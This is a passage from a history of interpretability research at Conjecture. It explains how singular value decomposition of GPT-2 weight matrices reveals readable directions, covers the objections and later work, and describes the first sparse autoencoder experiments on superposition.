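The GPT-2 text samples also came from EleutherAI, from the test portion of its dataset, the Pile. The clusters clearly reflect the dataset's mixture of sources, which includes film dialogue, court opinions, medical papers and school arithmetic. After the project ended, Shafran and colleagues trained their regions on 100 million activations from the Pile.

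The polytope team studied InceptionV1 and OpenAI's GPT-2 rather than an EleutherAI model, although Black had led the work on GPT-NeoX-20B. The paper explains the choice of InceptionV1 but not of GPT-2. The most likely reason is size. An MLP layer in GPT-NeoX-20B has about 24,600 hidden neurons, eight times as many as in GPT-2 small, and clustering was already demanding on the smaller model.

Another reason for using GPT-2 was probably that other researchers knew it well. The team did have access to larger models, since co-author Carlos Ramón Guevara, posting as CRG, mentions trying an experiment on the weights of EleutherAI's GPT-J. Still, GPT-2 fitted poorly with an agenda for models with many billions of parameters.

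Conjecture's clearest break with EleutherAI was in its writing, since EleutherAI had usually written quickly and informally. The polytope paper thanks 21 people by name, 17 of them from outside the company, including Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Leahy and colleagues later judged that they had spent too long on feedback and polish and could have released the results sooner. They had wanted to impress funders and avoid embarrassing themselves. The team then turned to shorter projects, the best known of which was a search for meaningful directions in the weights.

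## Singular value decomposition of weight matrices

Beren Millidge and Sid Black carried out that search on GPT-2. They reported it in November 2022, two months after the polytope paper, in Conjecture's Alignment Forum post *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices Are Highly Interpretable*. Black gave Millidge most of the credit.

The method uses singular value decomposition to split a weight matrix into pairs of directions, one that the matrix reads from and one that it writes to, and translates those directions into words. It needs only the weights. Researchers don't have to collect text or run the model, so it takes much less effort and compute than methods that rely on activations.

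### From a matrix to a list of words

A weight matrix $W$ turns an input vector $x$ into an output $xW$. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites the matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top,\qquad\text{so}\qquad xW=\sum_i \sigma_i\,(x\cdot u_i)\,v_i.$$

Each part of the decomposition takes the component of the input along $u_i$, multiplies it by a strength $\sigma_i$, called a singular value, and adds that much of $v_i$ to the output. By convention, the singular values are listed from largest to smallest. The vectors $u_i$ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the same is true of the $v_i$. The rank of the matrix is the number of singular values above zero.

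For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=3\cdot\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+1\cdot\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are 3 and 1, with corresponding vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. This matrix is symmetric, so its input and output directions are the same. For the input (2, 0), the component with singular value 3 contributes (3, 3) and the component with singular value 1 contributes (1, −1). Their sum is (4, 2), the same result as multiplying the input by the matrix directly.

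Millidge and Black kept whichever vectors lie in the residual stream. An MLP's input matrix reads from the stream, so they took its $u_i$. The output matrix writes to the stream, so they took its $v_i$. An attention head's OV circuit has the stream at both ends, and there they usually took the directions it writes to. They then multiplied each vector by the unembedding matrix, as the logit lens does with activations, and read off the tokens with the highest scores:

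$$\text{scores}_i = v_i^\top W_U.$$

Suppose the vocabulary consists of "fire" at (1, 1), "ice" at (−1, −1) and "the" at (1, −1). The vector (1, 1)/√2 gives "fire" a score of 1.41, "the" 0 and "ice" −1.41, so a researcher would label it as being about fire. The other vector, (1, −1)/√2, gives "the" 1.41 and the other two words 0. Reversing the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the matrix unchanged, so the sign of each pair is arbitrary, and with the first vector reversed, "ice" would have the highest score.

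*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) had introduced the idea of translating weights into words only a few months earlier. It projected all of a transformer's weight matrices onto the vocabulary, mainly in GPT-2 medium, and handled MLPs neuron by neuron. Millidge and Black tried the code and called the headline results "quite cherrypicked", because most neurons they looked at seemed polysemantic. They projected singular vectors instead of individual neurons.

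In attention heads, singular value decomposition also removes an arbitrary choice. Dar and colleagues divided each OV circuit into "subheads", one for each of the head's internal dimensions. But rotating those dimensions, and adjusting the value and output matrices to match, produces different subheads without changing what the head does. The singular vectors depend only on the product of the two matrices, which the rotation does not change.

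### Word lists in GPT-2

Most of the post's examples come from GPT-2 medium, which has about 300 million parameters and 24 layers with 16 heads each. In layer 22, nearly all of one head's vectors were about reading and media, including one for words about writing and others for recordings, newspapers and Twitter. Another head's vectors were about places, except for one about computer operating systems. A third head had no overall theme, but its individual vectors were clearly about frost, rain, dogs, and killing and the undead. Some heads yielded only punctuation patterns or nothing recognisable.

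The vector with the largest singular value was usually one of the least interesting, because it corresponded to the most common words in the language. Researchers who had used SVD on image networks commented that they had seen the same thing. In one of their models, the top direction in several layers responded to a furry texture common to many animals.

In one attention head, the top singular vector corresponded to what Millidge and Black took to be the rarest tokens. A later commenter spotted "GoldMagikarp" among them. Other researchers had found in early 2023 that this token and a few like it make GPT models behave strangely, apparently because they rarely appeared in the training data.

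Both ends of a direction often had a meaning. Usually they were two aspects of one topic, but sometimes they were opposites, such as fire and ice. Millidge and Black thought this made sense because texts rarely need both at once, so the network loses little by storing them along the same direction.

The MLP matrices each covered more unrelated topics than the attention heads. Their vectors also stayed readable further down the list, often past the fiftieth, but were mostly meaningless by about the hundredth. An OV circuit in GPT-2 medium has a rank of only 64, so its list of vectors is much shorter. The clearest themes were in the later layers for both kinds of matrix. Around layer 5 most vectors were unreadable, and the readable ones often concerned grammar or spelling, such as adverbs ending in -ly or fragments of words.

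As a control, Millidge and Black applied the method to matrices of random numbers and found no themes. The themes therefore come from training, not from the projection onto the vocabulary alone.

### Counting the readable directions

To avoid relying on selected examples, Millidge and Black also judged by hand the 40 strongest directions in each of the 24 MLPs of GPT-2 medium, 960 in all. This took about six hours, or roughly three directions a minute. A direction passed if about 70 to 80 percent of its top tokens fitted one theme. They rejected directions that mixed two themes, as well as most borderline cases.

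The share that passed rose steadily from early to late layers. It was low for the strongest vector, highest for those in the middle of the list and lower again near the end. They estimated that about 70 to 80 percent of the top 50 directions in the later layers were highly interpretable.

Hand labelling would have been too slow for a large model. They calculated that labelling 50 directions from every attention head would take about 100 hours for GPT-2 medium and 330 hours for GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. For EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 44 layers of 64 heads, the same calculation gives 140,800 directions and about 780 hours.

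Millidge and Black therefore tried having a language model do the labelling, as Conjecture had promised in April. They gave GPT-3 a list of top tokens, presented the task as a verbal aptitude test, and asked what most of the words had in common, allowing the answer that they had no shared meaning. GPT-3's answers were unreliable. If the prompt contained too many examples with a theme, it gave themes to meaningless lists, and if it contained too few, it rejected every list. An example about fire could make it label unrelated lists as being about fire. Millidge and Black settled on mostly negative examples and added a second prompt, the verifier, in which they gave GPT-3 the list with the proposed label and asked whether the label was right. They counted a direction as interpretable only if it passed both steps.

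They ran this on the first 30 directions of the MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, medium and large. About 40–50 percent of the directions were judged interpretable in early layers and 80–90 percent in late ones, with an average of about 70–80 percent in each model. They stopped at 30 because of the cost of using GPT-3.

Hand and automatic labelling differed on how interpretability varied with a vector's rank. When labelled by hand, the strongest vector was usually uninterpretable and interpretability declined towards the end of the list, while GPT-3's scores stayed level from the first vector to the thirtieth. Millidge and Black called this "a major inconsistency" and did not resolve it.

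The prompt may be part of the explanation. Its first example is a list of very common words and punctuation marks, including "the", "and", "a", "is" and a full stop. The sample answer says that most of them are prepositions, though only five of the fifteen are. The example therefore encouraged GPT-3 to find a theme in the kind of list that the strongest vectors produce, which the human labellers had marked as meaningless. This would not explain the lack of a decline later on, which could come from GPT-3's general tendency to see themes. The authors say the verifier only partly corrected that tendency.

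The 70 to 80 percent figure is rough and probably too high. The researchers had no correct answers to check GPT-3 against, and sometimes preferred its judgement to their own. The post also gives no GPT-3 score for lists from random matrices, which would have shown how often the procedure finds a theme where none exists. But the hand labels, which were made by stricter rules, also indicate that many directions in the later layers are readable.

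Researchers have since developed better tests. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) describes a method that labels singular vectors from text instead of token lists. A program scans five million tokens of the Pile and collects the 16 passages that activate a vector most strongly. A language model then writes an explanation, which is then tested by using it to tell 8 other activating passages from 20 random ones. The model explains the two ends of each vector separately. Millidge and Black had also planned to look for passages that strongly activate each vector.

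*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies a similar check to single weights. Its automatic pipeline describes when a weight matters and tests the description on new data. In ordinary models, only 5 to 9 percent of weights passed. The two figures are not directly comparable, because single weights are smaller units than singular vectors and there is less reason to expect them to be meaningful. Still, predicting new data is a harder test for a label than sounding plausible.

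### Searching the weights and editing them

Since singular vectors correspond to words, one can also start from words and look for vectors. Millidge and Black turned a set of search terms into a vector and listed the directions in the network most similar to it. They measured similarity by the cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, and used a threshold of 0.15. Two random vectors in GPT-2 medium's 1,024-dimensional stream typically have a cosine of about 0.03, positive or negative, so the threshold is about five times the size expected by chance.

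A search for words related to fire found the known fire direction and also returned ice and rain, with strongly negative similarities. The translation lost a lot of information. Even searching for a direction using its own top tokens gave a similarity of only about 0.5.

Editing is simpler. To remove a direction, one subtracts its part from the matrix:

$$W' = W-\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top.$$

In the small example, removing the stronger part leaves

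$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The input (2, 0) now gives (1, −1) instead of (4, 2). The score for "fire" falls from 6 to 0, while the score for "the" stays at 2. This edit takes one subtraction, whereas ROME, the fact-editing method from David Bau's group, has to search for the best change by optimisation.

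Millidge and Black tested it on the head in layer 22 that had a fire direction. They gave the model a text that strongly suggested the word "fire" and measured how removing different directions changed the word's probability. Removing the fire direction lowered the probability far more than removing other directions, and removing the ice direction raised it. The edit had the effect expected from the label a person had read off the weights, which is better evidence for the label than the word lists alone.

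But one such edit was rarely enough to change what the model wrote. The proposed explanation is that many heads and MLPs do similar work. Suppose other heads have already written (2, 2) into the stream in the small example. With the original matrix, the stream becomes (6, 4), and "fire" scores 10 against 2 for "the". After the edit, it becomes (3, 1), and "fire" still scores higher, 4 to 2.

Several commenters wanted a stronger demonstration, such as finding all the directions for some kind of toxic speech and removing them together. One asked what would happen if someone deleted every unreadable direction, or every readable one. Millidge replied that he had not tried it but suspected it would scramble the network. The authors hoped to combine several edits into one reliable edit, but the post does not contain one.

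### Unstable vectors, word counts and the rank limit

The most technical objection in the comments was that singular vectors are not always well defined. Take twice the identity matrix:

$$2I=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both singular values are 2, so any two directions at right angles can serve as singular vectors. With (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, the vocabulary from before gives one vector about fire and one about "the". With the equally valid pair (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first vector gives equal scores to "fire" and "the". Software has to pick one pair, and whether the matrix looks interpretable depends on which one it picks. If the singular values are close but not equal, a little noise in the weights can also determine whether the matrix looks interpretable. The commenter had seen a graph in the post where nearly all of one head's singular values appeared to be about the same.

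Millidge answered that the graph was misleading. It ran past the 64th singular value, where the values drop to almost zero, and this made the earlier values look flat. His redrawn graph showed the values falling roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and he thought none was close enough to its neighbours to cause problems.

This deals with the extreme case but only partly with the milder one. If the largest value was about 10, as the commenter had read it, an even decline to 0.6 over 64 steps leaves neighbouring values only about 5 percent apart, so some mixing between neighbouring vectors is likely. Such mixing would be hard to notice in a head with a single broad theme, since a mixture of a vector about newspapers and one about books would still look like a vector about reading. The theme of a head is therefore better supported than the exact meaning of any one vector in it.

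Another commenter pointed out that SVD also produces themes from much simpler data. Latent semantic analysis, an old technique for searching documents, does this without a neural network or any processing of meaning, by counting how often each word occurs in each document and applying SVD to the table of counts. Suppose one document uses "fire" and "flame" three times each, and another uses "ice" and "frost" twice each. The strongest singular vector then contains "fire" and "flame" in equal parts, and the next contains "ice" and "frost".

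The commenter was unsure whether readable vectors are weak evidence of semantic processing or whether much of what people call semantic processing is statistical association of this kind. Millidge and Black had described the vague word groups in GPT-2's early layers as "association clusters", and the commenter suggested that these might match the groups that word counts give. Comparing them would have been a good test. The random matrices do not address the commenter's concern, because they show only that the themes come from training, and a table of word counts is not random either. The edits address it better, because they show that the fire direction affects the model's output.

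The objection that later research took furthest is that SVD finds too few directions. It cannot return more directions than the rank of the matrix, and they are always at right angles. A network in superposition needs more directions than that, and they cannot all be at right angles. Suppose three neurons write in the three directions from the earlier example of superposition, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). These directions are the rows of a 3×2 matrix. SVD gives only two directions for this matrix, and at most one of them can match a feature. Both singular values are 1.22, so any two directions at right angles are a valid result, and SVD may return two that match no feature.

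Millidge agreed that SVD could not recover everything in such a case, but hoped it would still find a reasonable share of the important directions. He thought that if a network places similar features close together, a singular vector might represent their average. He said the team was already trying sparse coding, which does not have this limit, in a parallel project.

### Back to directions after the polytope paper

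Millidge and Black concluded that their results gave "relatively strong support" to the idea that networks represent features as directions. A reader asked how this fitted with the polytope paper, in which Black and his co-authors had warned that a direction may keep its meaning only within some range of lengths. Millidge replied that it did not really fit. He said the new work simply assumed that directions were the right unit, and the team was trying different perspectives without committing to any of them.

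There are good reasons why the two projects reached different conclusions. The polytope paper's clearest evidence against directions came from scaling activations in InceptionV1, which lacks a transformer's residual stream. Every layer of a transformer reads from and writes to this stream linearly, through matrices. Millidge and Black argued that a transformer should therefore store most of its information linearly, apart from the effect of LayerNorm. The polytope team's own test on GPT-2 had also found mostly meaningful directions.

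The method also cannot produce evidence for polytopes. Every matrix has singular vectors, which are directions by definition. A readable singular vector supports the directions view, but when one is unreadable, it is unclear whether the network uses a different set of directions or something nonlinear. One commenter warned against concluding too much from how easily linear methods find linear features. Black agreed in a comment that linear features were almost certainly the easiest to find.

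Some of the vectors in the hand-labelled set clearly mixed several meanings, which the researchers noted as evidence against a pure version of the directions view. The method also never worked on the query and key matrices, which determine which tokens an attention head attends to. The researchers suspected that these matrices deal mostly with syntax and position, so translating them into words gives nonsense.

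Another disadvantage of weights is that, unlike activations, they don't show what a network does with a particular input, only what it could do with any input. Millidge and Black compared their approach to checking a program's source code before running it. They hoped the approach could become a first defence against harmful behaviour, and Black suggested using it during training to look for signs of deception. They also admitted that weights probably reveal more about average behaviour than about the extreme behaviour that matters most for alignment.

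### Singular vectors in later research

Other researchers have adopted the method and still credit the post. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) cites the post for the idea of relating singular vectors to the unembedding matrix. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies SVD to the OV circuits of CLIP, a model that connects images with text.

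*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, also from ICML 2026, notes that several studies had observed a match between singular vectors and features without a sound justification for it. The paper reports that the two align reliably in a model whose features researchers can observe directly, and proves that they should align under a range of conditions. The proof does not show whether a given language model meets those conditions.

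Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, tested whether GPT-2 small uses its singular directions separately. They gave each direction an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, then trained these weights to keep the model's predictions the same on one task while switching off as many directions as possible. They replaced what they switched off in the OV circuits and MLPs with the corresponding signal from a slightly altered prompt.

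One task was to complete sentences such as "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to" with the right name. Removing 91 percent of the model's directions lowered its accuracy from 79 to 70 percent. On a second task, choosing "he" or "she", removing 97 percent lowered accuracy from 77 to 75 percent. Results were worse on a third task, comparing numbers, where the exact-match score was 0.33.

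Ahmad and colleagues also found several functions in a single attention head. One direction separated people from actions, another, only the 28th strongest, picked out names, and the strongest responded almost exclusively to the first token of the text. Keeping directions selected by training also preserved the model's behaviour better than keeping the same number of the strongest ones. A direction's strength is therefore a poor guide to its importance, which matters for Millidge and Black's counts because they looked only at the strongest directions in each list.

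Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, looked at the other end of the list. They used a result from the mathematics of random matrices, the Marchenko–Pastur law. For a large random matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, where $m$ is the smaller number and the entries have standard deviation $s$, it puts all singular values between

$$s\sqrt n\left(1-\sqrt{m/n}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad s\sqrt n\left(1+\sqrt{m/n}\right).$$

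If the matrix is four times as wide as it is tall, as in many MLPs, these limits are 0.5 and 1.5 times $s\sqrt n$. A singular value outside them is a sign that training has changed the matrix. In an MLP matrix from Google's BERT, Staats and colleagues found singular values both above and below these limits, and the corresponding singular vectors matched the main directions of the model's activations. The same was true of MLPs in EleutherAI's Pythia. Removing the smallest singular values did more damage after a model had been fine-tuned for a task than before. Staats and colleagues did not try to read these directions as words, so the directions may matter without having a meaning a person would recognise.

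Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, developed SVD of MLP layers into a full method of analysis. They treat each pair of singular vectors as a detector, which responds to a pattern in the input, and an effector, which determines the output. They then measure how much each pair contributes to a prediction, which the original word lists could not show. They tested the method on the GPT-2 family and found that it took orders of magnitude less computation than training sparse autoencoders or similar networks.

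A more basic weakness is that SVD ranks directions by what a matrix would do to an average random input, and real activations are not random. In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) ran text through Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, and compared how much of each layer's output lay along the chosen directions and along random ones. In the MLP of layer 12, the average direction from an SVD of the whole output matrix captured 1.5 percentage points more of the output than a random direction. When they cut the matrix into blocks of 512 hidden neurons and factored each block separately, the average direction captured 12.2 points more than a random one. The advantage disappeared only in the last layer's MLP.

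In the same experiments, Manvi and Tajreen tested the translation of vectors into words. They added a direction to the residual stream and compared the tokens that became more likely with the ranking predicted by the unembedding matrix. The rank correlations were between −0.03 and 0.07 for MLPs in the first six layers, and 0.91 in the last layer. Later layers transform whatever an early layer writes, so its direct translation into words is a poor guide to its eventual effect. Millidge and Black may have found so few readable vectors in GPT-2's early layers because the translation missed what the directions there meant.

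### More components than the rank allows

Lee Sharkey, the polytope paper's other lead author, went on to work on the rank limit directly. By 2025 he was at Apollo Research, a London AI safety research group. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025), on which he was the senior author, cites Millidge and Black's post and names two shortcomings of SVD: it cannot identify mechanisms in superposition, and it handles one matrix at a time, although a mechanism may span several layers.

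One proposal was to split all of a network's weights at once into components that meet three conditions. The components must add up to the original weights, as few of them as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be simple, which in practice means low rank and confined to few layers. The components SVD produces always add up to the original weights, but SVD does not take into account how many of them an input needs.

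SVD splits the matrix with three neurons and two columns into two parts, and an input that activates one neuron generally needs both. Splitting the matrix into its three rows gives three parts, and the same input needs only one. Braun and colleagues recovered the correct components in toy networks of this kind, but their method needed careful tuning. It also required far too much computing power for a real model, because each component could be as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation by building components from rank-one pieces, $u_c v_c^\top$, the same kind of piece that SVD produces.

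At Goodfire, Sharkey and several of the same researchers then applied the approach to a small language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) compares the method to an SVD with more pieces than the rank of the matrix. A second network estimates which pieces matter for each token, and training requires the model's output to stay the same when the other pieces are weakened or removed in any combination. An adversarial search looks for the most damaging combination, so that a piece isn't judged unimportant only because another cancels it out.

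Their model had four layers and 67 million parameters. The method used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces, with an average of 205 per token. Most had a recognisable role, and many in the attention layers spanned several heads, which a head-by-head SVD could not have found. Bushnaq and colleagues also changed how the model predicts emotions by editing its weights by hand.

With only the important pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12 percent of its training, and a 160-step adversarial search could still ruin its output. Some pieces had two unrelated functions, depending on whether the input pointed along or against them. Millidge and Black had seen much the same thing at the two ends of a singular vector.

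*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes each piece by the direction it reads, the direction it writes, and a gate that determines from the context whether the piece takes part. Singular vectors provide the two directions. The gate adds information about what the network does with a particular input, which Millidge and Black had said was missing from an analysis of weights.

Sharkey also worked on the nonlinear step inside an MLP, which SVD skips by treating the input and output matrices separately. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid the problem by changing the network. Their MLPs multiply two linear functions of the input together, with no ReLU or GELU. The strength of any chosen output can then be written exactly as

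$$x^\top Q x=\sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2,$$

where the $v_i$ are directions one can calculate from the weights, and each $\lambda_i$ says how strongly its direction raises or lowers the output. In networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, these directions look like strokes of the pen. The drawback is that it applies only to models built this way, and developers of large models mostly use other designs.

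### Public code and small models

The SVD project was closer to EleutherAI's way of working than the polytope paper was. It consisted mostly of quick experiments on the weights of a public model. Millidge and Black published their code, an interactive notebook and all of GPT-3's answers, and encouraged readers to try other heads and layers. EleutherAI's *knowledge-neurons* library was a precedent, though its method requires running the model many times.

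One commenter on the post argued that singular vectors miss the interesting part of what a matrix does, but withdrew the objection after someone on EleutherAI's server explained that SVD shows where a matrix reads from and writes to. Another reader liked the post but found it too polished, and asked for shorter posts that took less effort. Millidge promised that such posts were coming.

Millidge and Black stopped at GPT-2 large, which has fewer than one billion parameters and falls short of the scale Conjecture had promised in April. The method could have handled larger models, since factoring a matrix takes little compute, and Manvi and Tajreen have since done it for every layer of a model with two billion parameters. Labelling the results took more resources, even with GPT-3. More ambitious decompositions have so far needed even smaller models. The one that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed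 in 2026 is about half the size of GPT-2 small.

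## Short experiments and sparse autoencoders from late 2022

In the retrospective of 23 November 2022, Leahy and colleagues announced that Conjecture was replacing months-long "deep dives" like the polytope project with much faster "OODA loops". OODA stands for observe, orient, decide, act, a cycle from American military strategy that start-ups have adopted. Researchers would run a short experiment, look at the result and choose the next experiment. The founders also promised to publish faster and warned that some posts would be imperfect or even stupid.

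They mentioned research sprints but didn't say how long one lasted. The usual figure of two weeks comes from other people. Alex Flint, a reader, referred to two-week sprints in a comment, and a defender of the company later wrote that about three people had done the singular value decomposition (SVD) and sparse autoencoder work in two weeks.

Besides regretting the time spent on polish, the founders had been persuaded that much of the field's knowledge was in short, unpublished experiments. This view came from discussions between their interpretability team and researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and DeepMind, which the team summarised in Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research*. Neel Nanda strongly agreed, and thought a full day's work was often enough for a rough post worth reading. He added that academics avoid sharing partial results because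 they lose credit if someone else publishes first, while a company's staff can share them more freely. Flint was less sure, writing that people who had made real progress on alignment seemed to have done it by staring at the problem for a long time. He also asked how the team chose what to work on in each sprint, but nobody from Conjecture answered.

The founders said the interpretability team had learned more in the two months since late September, when the polytope paper went online, than in the first six months. There is no way to check this claim, and the comparison is a little unfair because the company spent some of those first six months hiring and building the tools that the later experiments used. Output did visibly increase, with Conjecture publishing the SVD post, the sparse autoencoder report and three smaller pieces between November and early January.

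### A start-up practice that resembled EleutherAI's

The founders never mentioned EleutherAI when they explained the new method, though it looks like a return to old habits, since EleutherAI's members had also shared results quickly and informally. In *Conjecture Second Hiring Round* (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022), which they posted the same day, they called Conjecture a start-up where "people's responsibilities change quickly" and asked for staff who could switch projects at short notice. They also mentioned the "hacker/pirate scrappiness" advertised on the company's website, a description that would have suited EleutherAI too.

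Other laboratories arrived at similar practices without this history. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) asks readers to treat its results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind later adopted a two-week limit for exploratory work, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls "aggressive". In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that after two weeks researchers should look for an objective task that tests whether they have found something true and useful. If they haven't, he says, they should try another approach or problem.

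Conjecture also published less of its code than EleutherAI had. It released code with the SVD post but kept its sparse autoencoder code proprietary. The sources therefore support the start-up explanation better, although Leahy and Black were used to working this way and probably needed little persuading.

### Finding more features than dimensions

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published the most influential work to come from the new method, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, as an interim research report on 13 December 2022. It addressed the rank limit of SVD. Researchers at Anthropic had recently demonstrated superposition in small networks whose features are rarely active.

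This rarity also makes the features easier to recover. Take the earlier example of three features that share two neurons, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activation (1, 0) could come from the first feature alone at strength 1, or from all three at strengths 2, 1 and 1, because 2 × (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) + (−0.5, −0.87) is also (1, 0). The two neuron values alone cannot determine the three strengths, but if features are usually inactive, the first explanation is much more likely. Sparse coding methods, developed from the 1990s on, search for explanations with few active features.

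Sharkey, Braun and Millidge chose one of the simplest, a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input. Theirs takes an activation vector $x$ with $h$ entries, turns it into a longer list $c$ of $J$ coefficients, and rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$c=\text{ReLU}(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat x=Dc.$$

The columns of $D$ are the learned dictionary of directions, and each coefficient gives the strength of one of them. The ReLU keeps the coefficients from being negative. Training minimises the loss

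$$L=\frac1h\lVert x-Dc\rVert^2+\frac{\alpha}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}|c_j|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of the coefficients, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. In the example, the coefficients add up to 1 in the first explanation and 4 in the second, so the penalty favours the first. Every column of $D$ must have length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking all the coefficients and lengthening the directions to compensate.

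The penalty also affects which directions the autoencoder learns. A dictionary of (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) could rebuild any activation of the two neurons perfectly. But to rebuild the second feature, (−0.5, 0.87), it would need coefficients of 0.5 and 0.87, which add up to 1.37, while a dictionary that contains the feature needs only one coefficient of 1.

This loss has two defects, which Sharkey discussed in a later review of the report. One is that the L1 penalty makes the coefficients too small. Suppose an autoencoder with one feature has to reproduce the number 2, and its loss is the squared error plus the size of its answer, $(a-2)^2+a$. A commenter worked out that this loss is lowest at $a=1.5$, not 2. An autoencoder that keeps only the *K* largest coefficients avoids this because it doesn't need the penalty.

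The other defect was the division by $J$. Doubling the dictionary size halves the penalty on each coefficient, even though the data contain no more features. This is probably at least part of the reason larger dictionaries needed a larger $\alpha$ in the experiments. Sharkey called the choice "pretty silly" and credited Logan Smith, who worked on a follow-up, with noticing it.

### Toy data with known features

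A real network comes with no list of its features, so the team first made artificial data. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space as features and built each data point by adding up five of them on average, each scaled by a random number between 0 and 1. They made some features more common than others and also meant some to tend to occur together. A commenter pointed out that their procedure only made the frequencies of different features related, and that whether one feature was present in a given data point was still independent of whether another was. One of the researchers agreed.

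They measured success by the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). For each true feature $F_g$, one finds the dictionary entry that points in the most similar direction, and then averages these best matches over all $G$ features:

$$\text{MMCS}=\frac1G\sum_{g=1}^{G}\max_j\,\cos(D_j,F_g).$$

If the best matches for two features were 1 and 0.6, the score would be 0.8. A perfect dictionary scores 1, and 512 random directions in this space would score about 0.19. Surplus entries, such as extra copies of the same feature, don't affect the score.

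With a dictionary of 512 entries, the autoencoder recovered the features when $\alpha$ was between about 0.03 and 0.3. Below that range, it could still reconstruct the data well using the wrong directions, so low reconstruction error did not prove that it had found the features. Dictionary size mattered less. Dictionaries with up to eight times as many entries as features still recovered almost all of the features.

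The result slightly surprised the authors and others working on the problem, who had thought the autoencoder might minimise its loss without finding the true directions. There was already a mathematical proof that minimising an L1 penalty can recover sparse features, but it was useful to learn that such a simple network could do it in practice. The toy data were favourable, though, with only twice as many features as dimensions, no background noise and no features that really occurred together.

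### The first try on a language model

The team then trained a small language model on the Wikipedia part of EleutherAI's dataset, the Pile. The model had six layers, 31 million parameters, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 1,024 neurons in each MLP layer. The researchers trained autoencoders on its MLP activations, with dictionaries of up to 102,400 entries.

Since they did not know the true features, they needed other signs that a dictionary had the right size and penalty. They had tested three on the toy data:

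- Dead entries, which never become active. These hardly ever appeared unless the dictionary had more entries than there were features.
- A flat stretch in the loss. As $\alpha$ rose, the reconstruction error stayed level over the range that recovered the features and then jumped.
- Agreement between dictionaries. The researchers reasoned that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so two that had both found the true features should match.

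The third sign was doubtful even on the toy data. A reader who wrote an explanation of the report noticed that agreement seemed to be highest for a dictionary half the correct size. The reader suspected that a small dictionary learns the most common features first, so it would match a larger one despite missing half the features.

On the language model, the signs did not point to a consistent dictionary size. No entries died, even in the largest dictionary. The loss had no clear plateau that would identify a size, and the agreement between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4. The researchers suggested several possible reasons, including dictionaries that were still too small, too little training, noise in real activations, and features that are not single fixed directions.

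If the lack of dead entries meant that the dictionaries were too small, the layer had more than 100,000 features. The authors called this evidence very weak, but calculated that it would imply over 400 features for each dimension of the residual stream, or 100 for each MLP neuron. Interpreting the largest models in this way might then cost more than training them. The authors were becoming more interested in Anthropic's suggested alternative of building models without superposition.

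The simplest explanation turned out to be too little training. In January and February 2023 the team repeated the experiment on a much smaller model, with 16 entries in its residual stream and 64 neurons in each MLP layer. They also made the toy data harder by giving it eight times as many features as dimensions. The two sets of charts now looked much more alike, and the team estimated that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, of which about 600 would be easy to label.

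*Minor sparse coding update*, by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, lists some of the features they found. One was active on the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", and another on the first 9 in dates such as 1945. In a random sample of 31 features, they marked six as polysemantic or possibly so, including one that combined equations with words about the brain. Sharkey later regretted publishing a specific number of features in the first report, because many readers took it too seriously despite the warnings.

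### From an interim report to a standard method

Conjecture's code was not public, so other researchers had to write their own. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (June 2023) reproduced the toy results, and its code is on GitHub. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai, an independent researcher, had also replicated the results by then.

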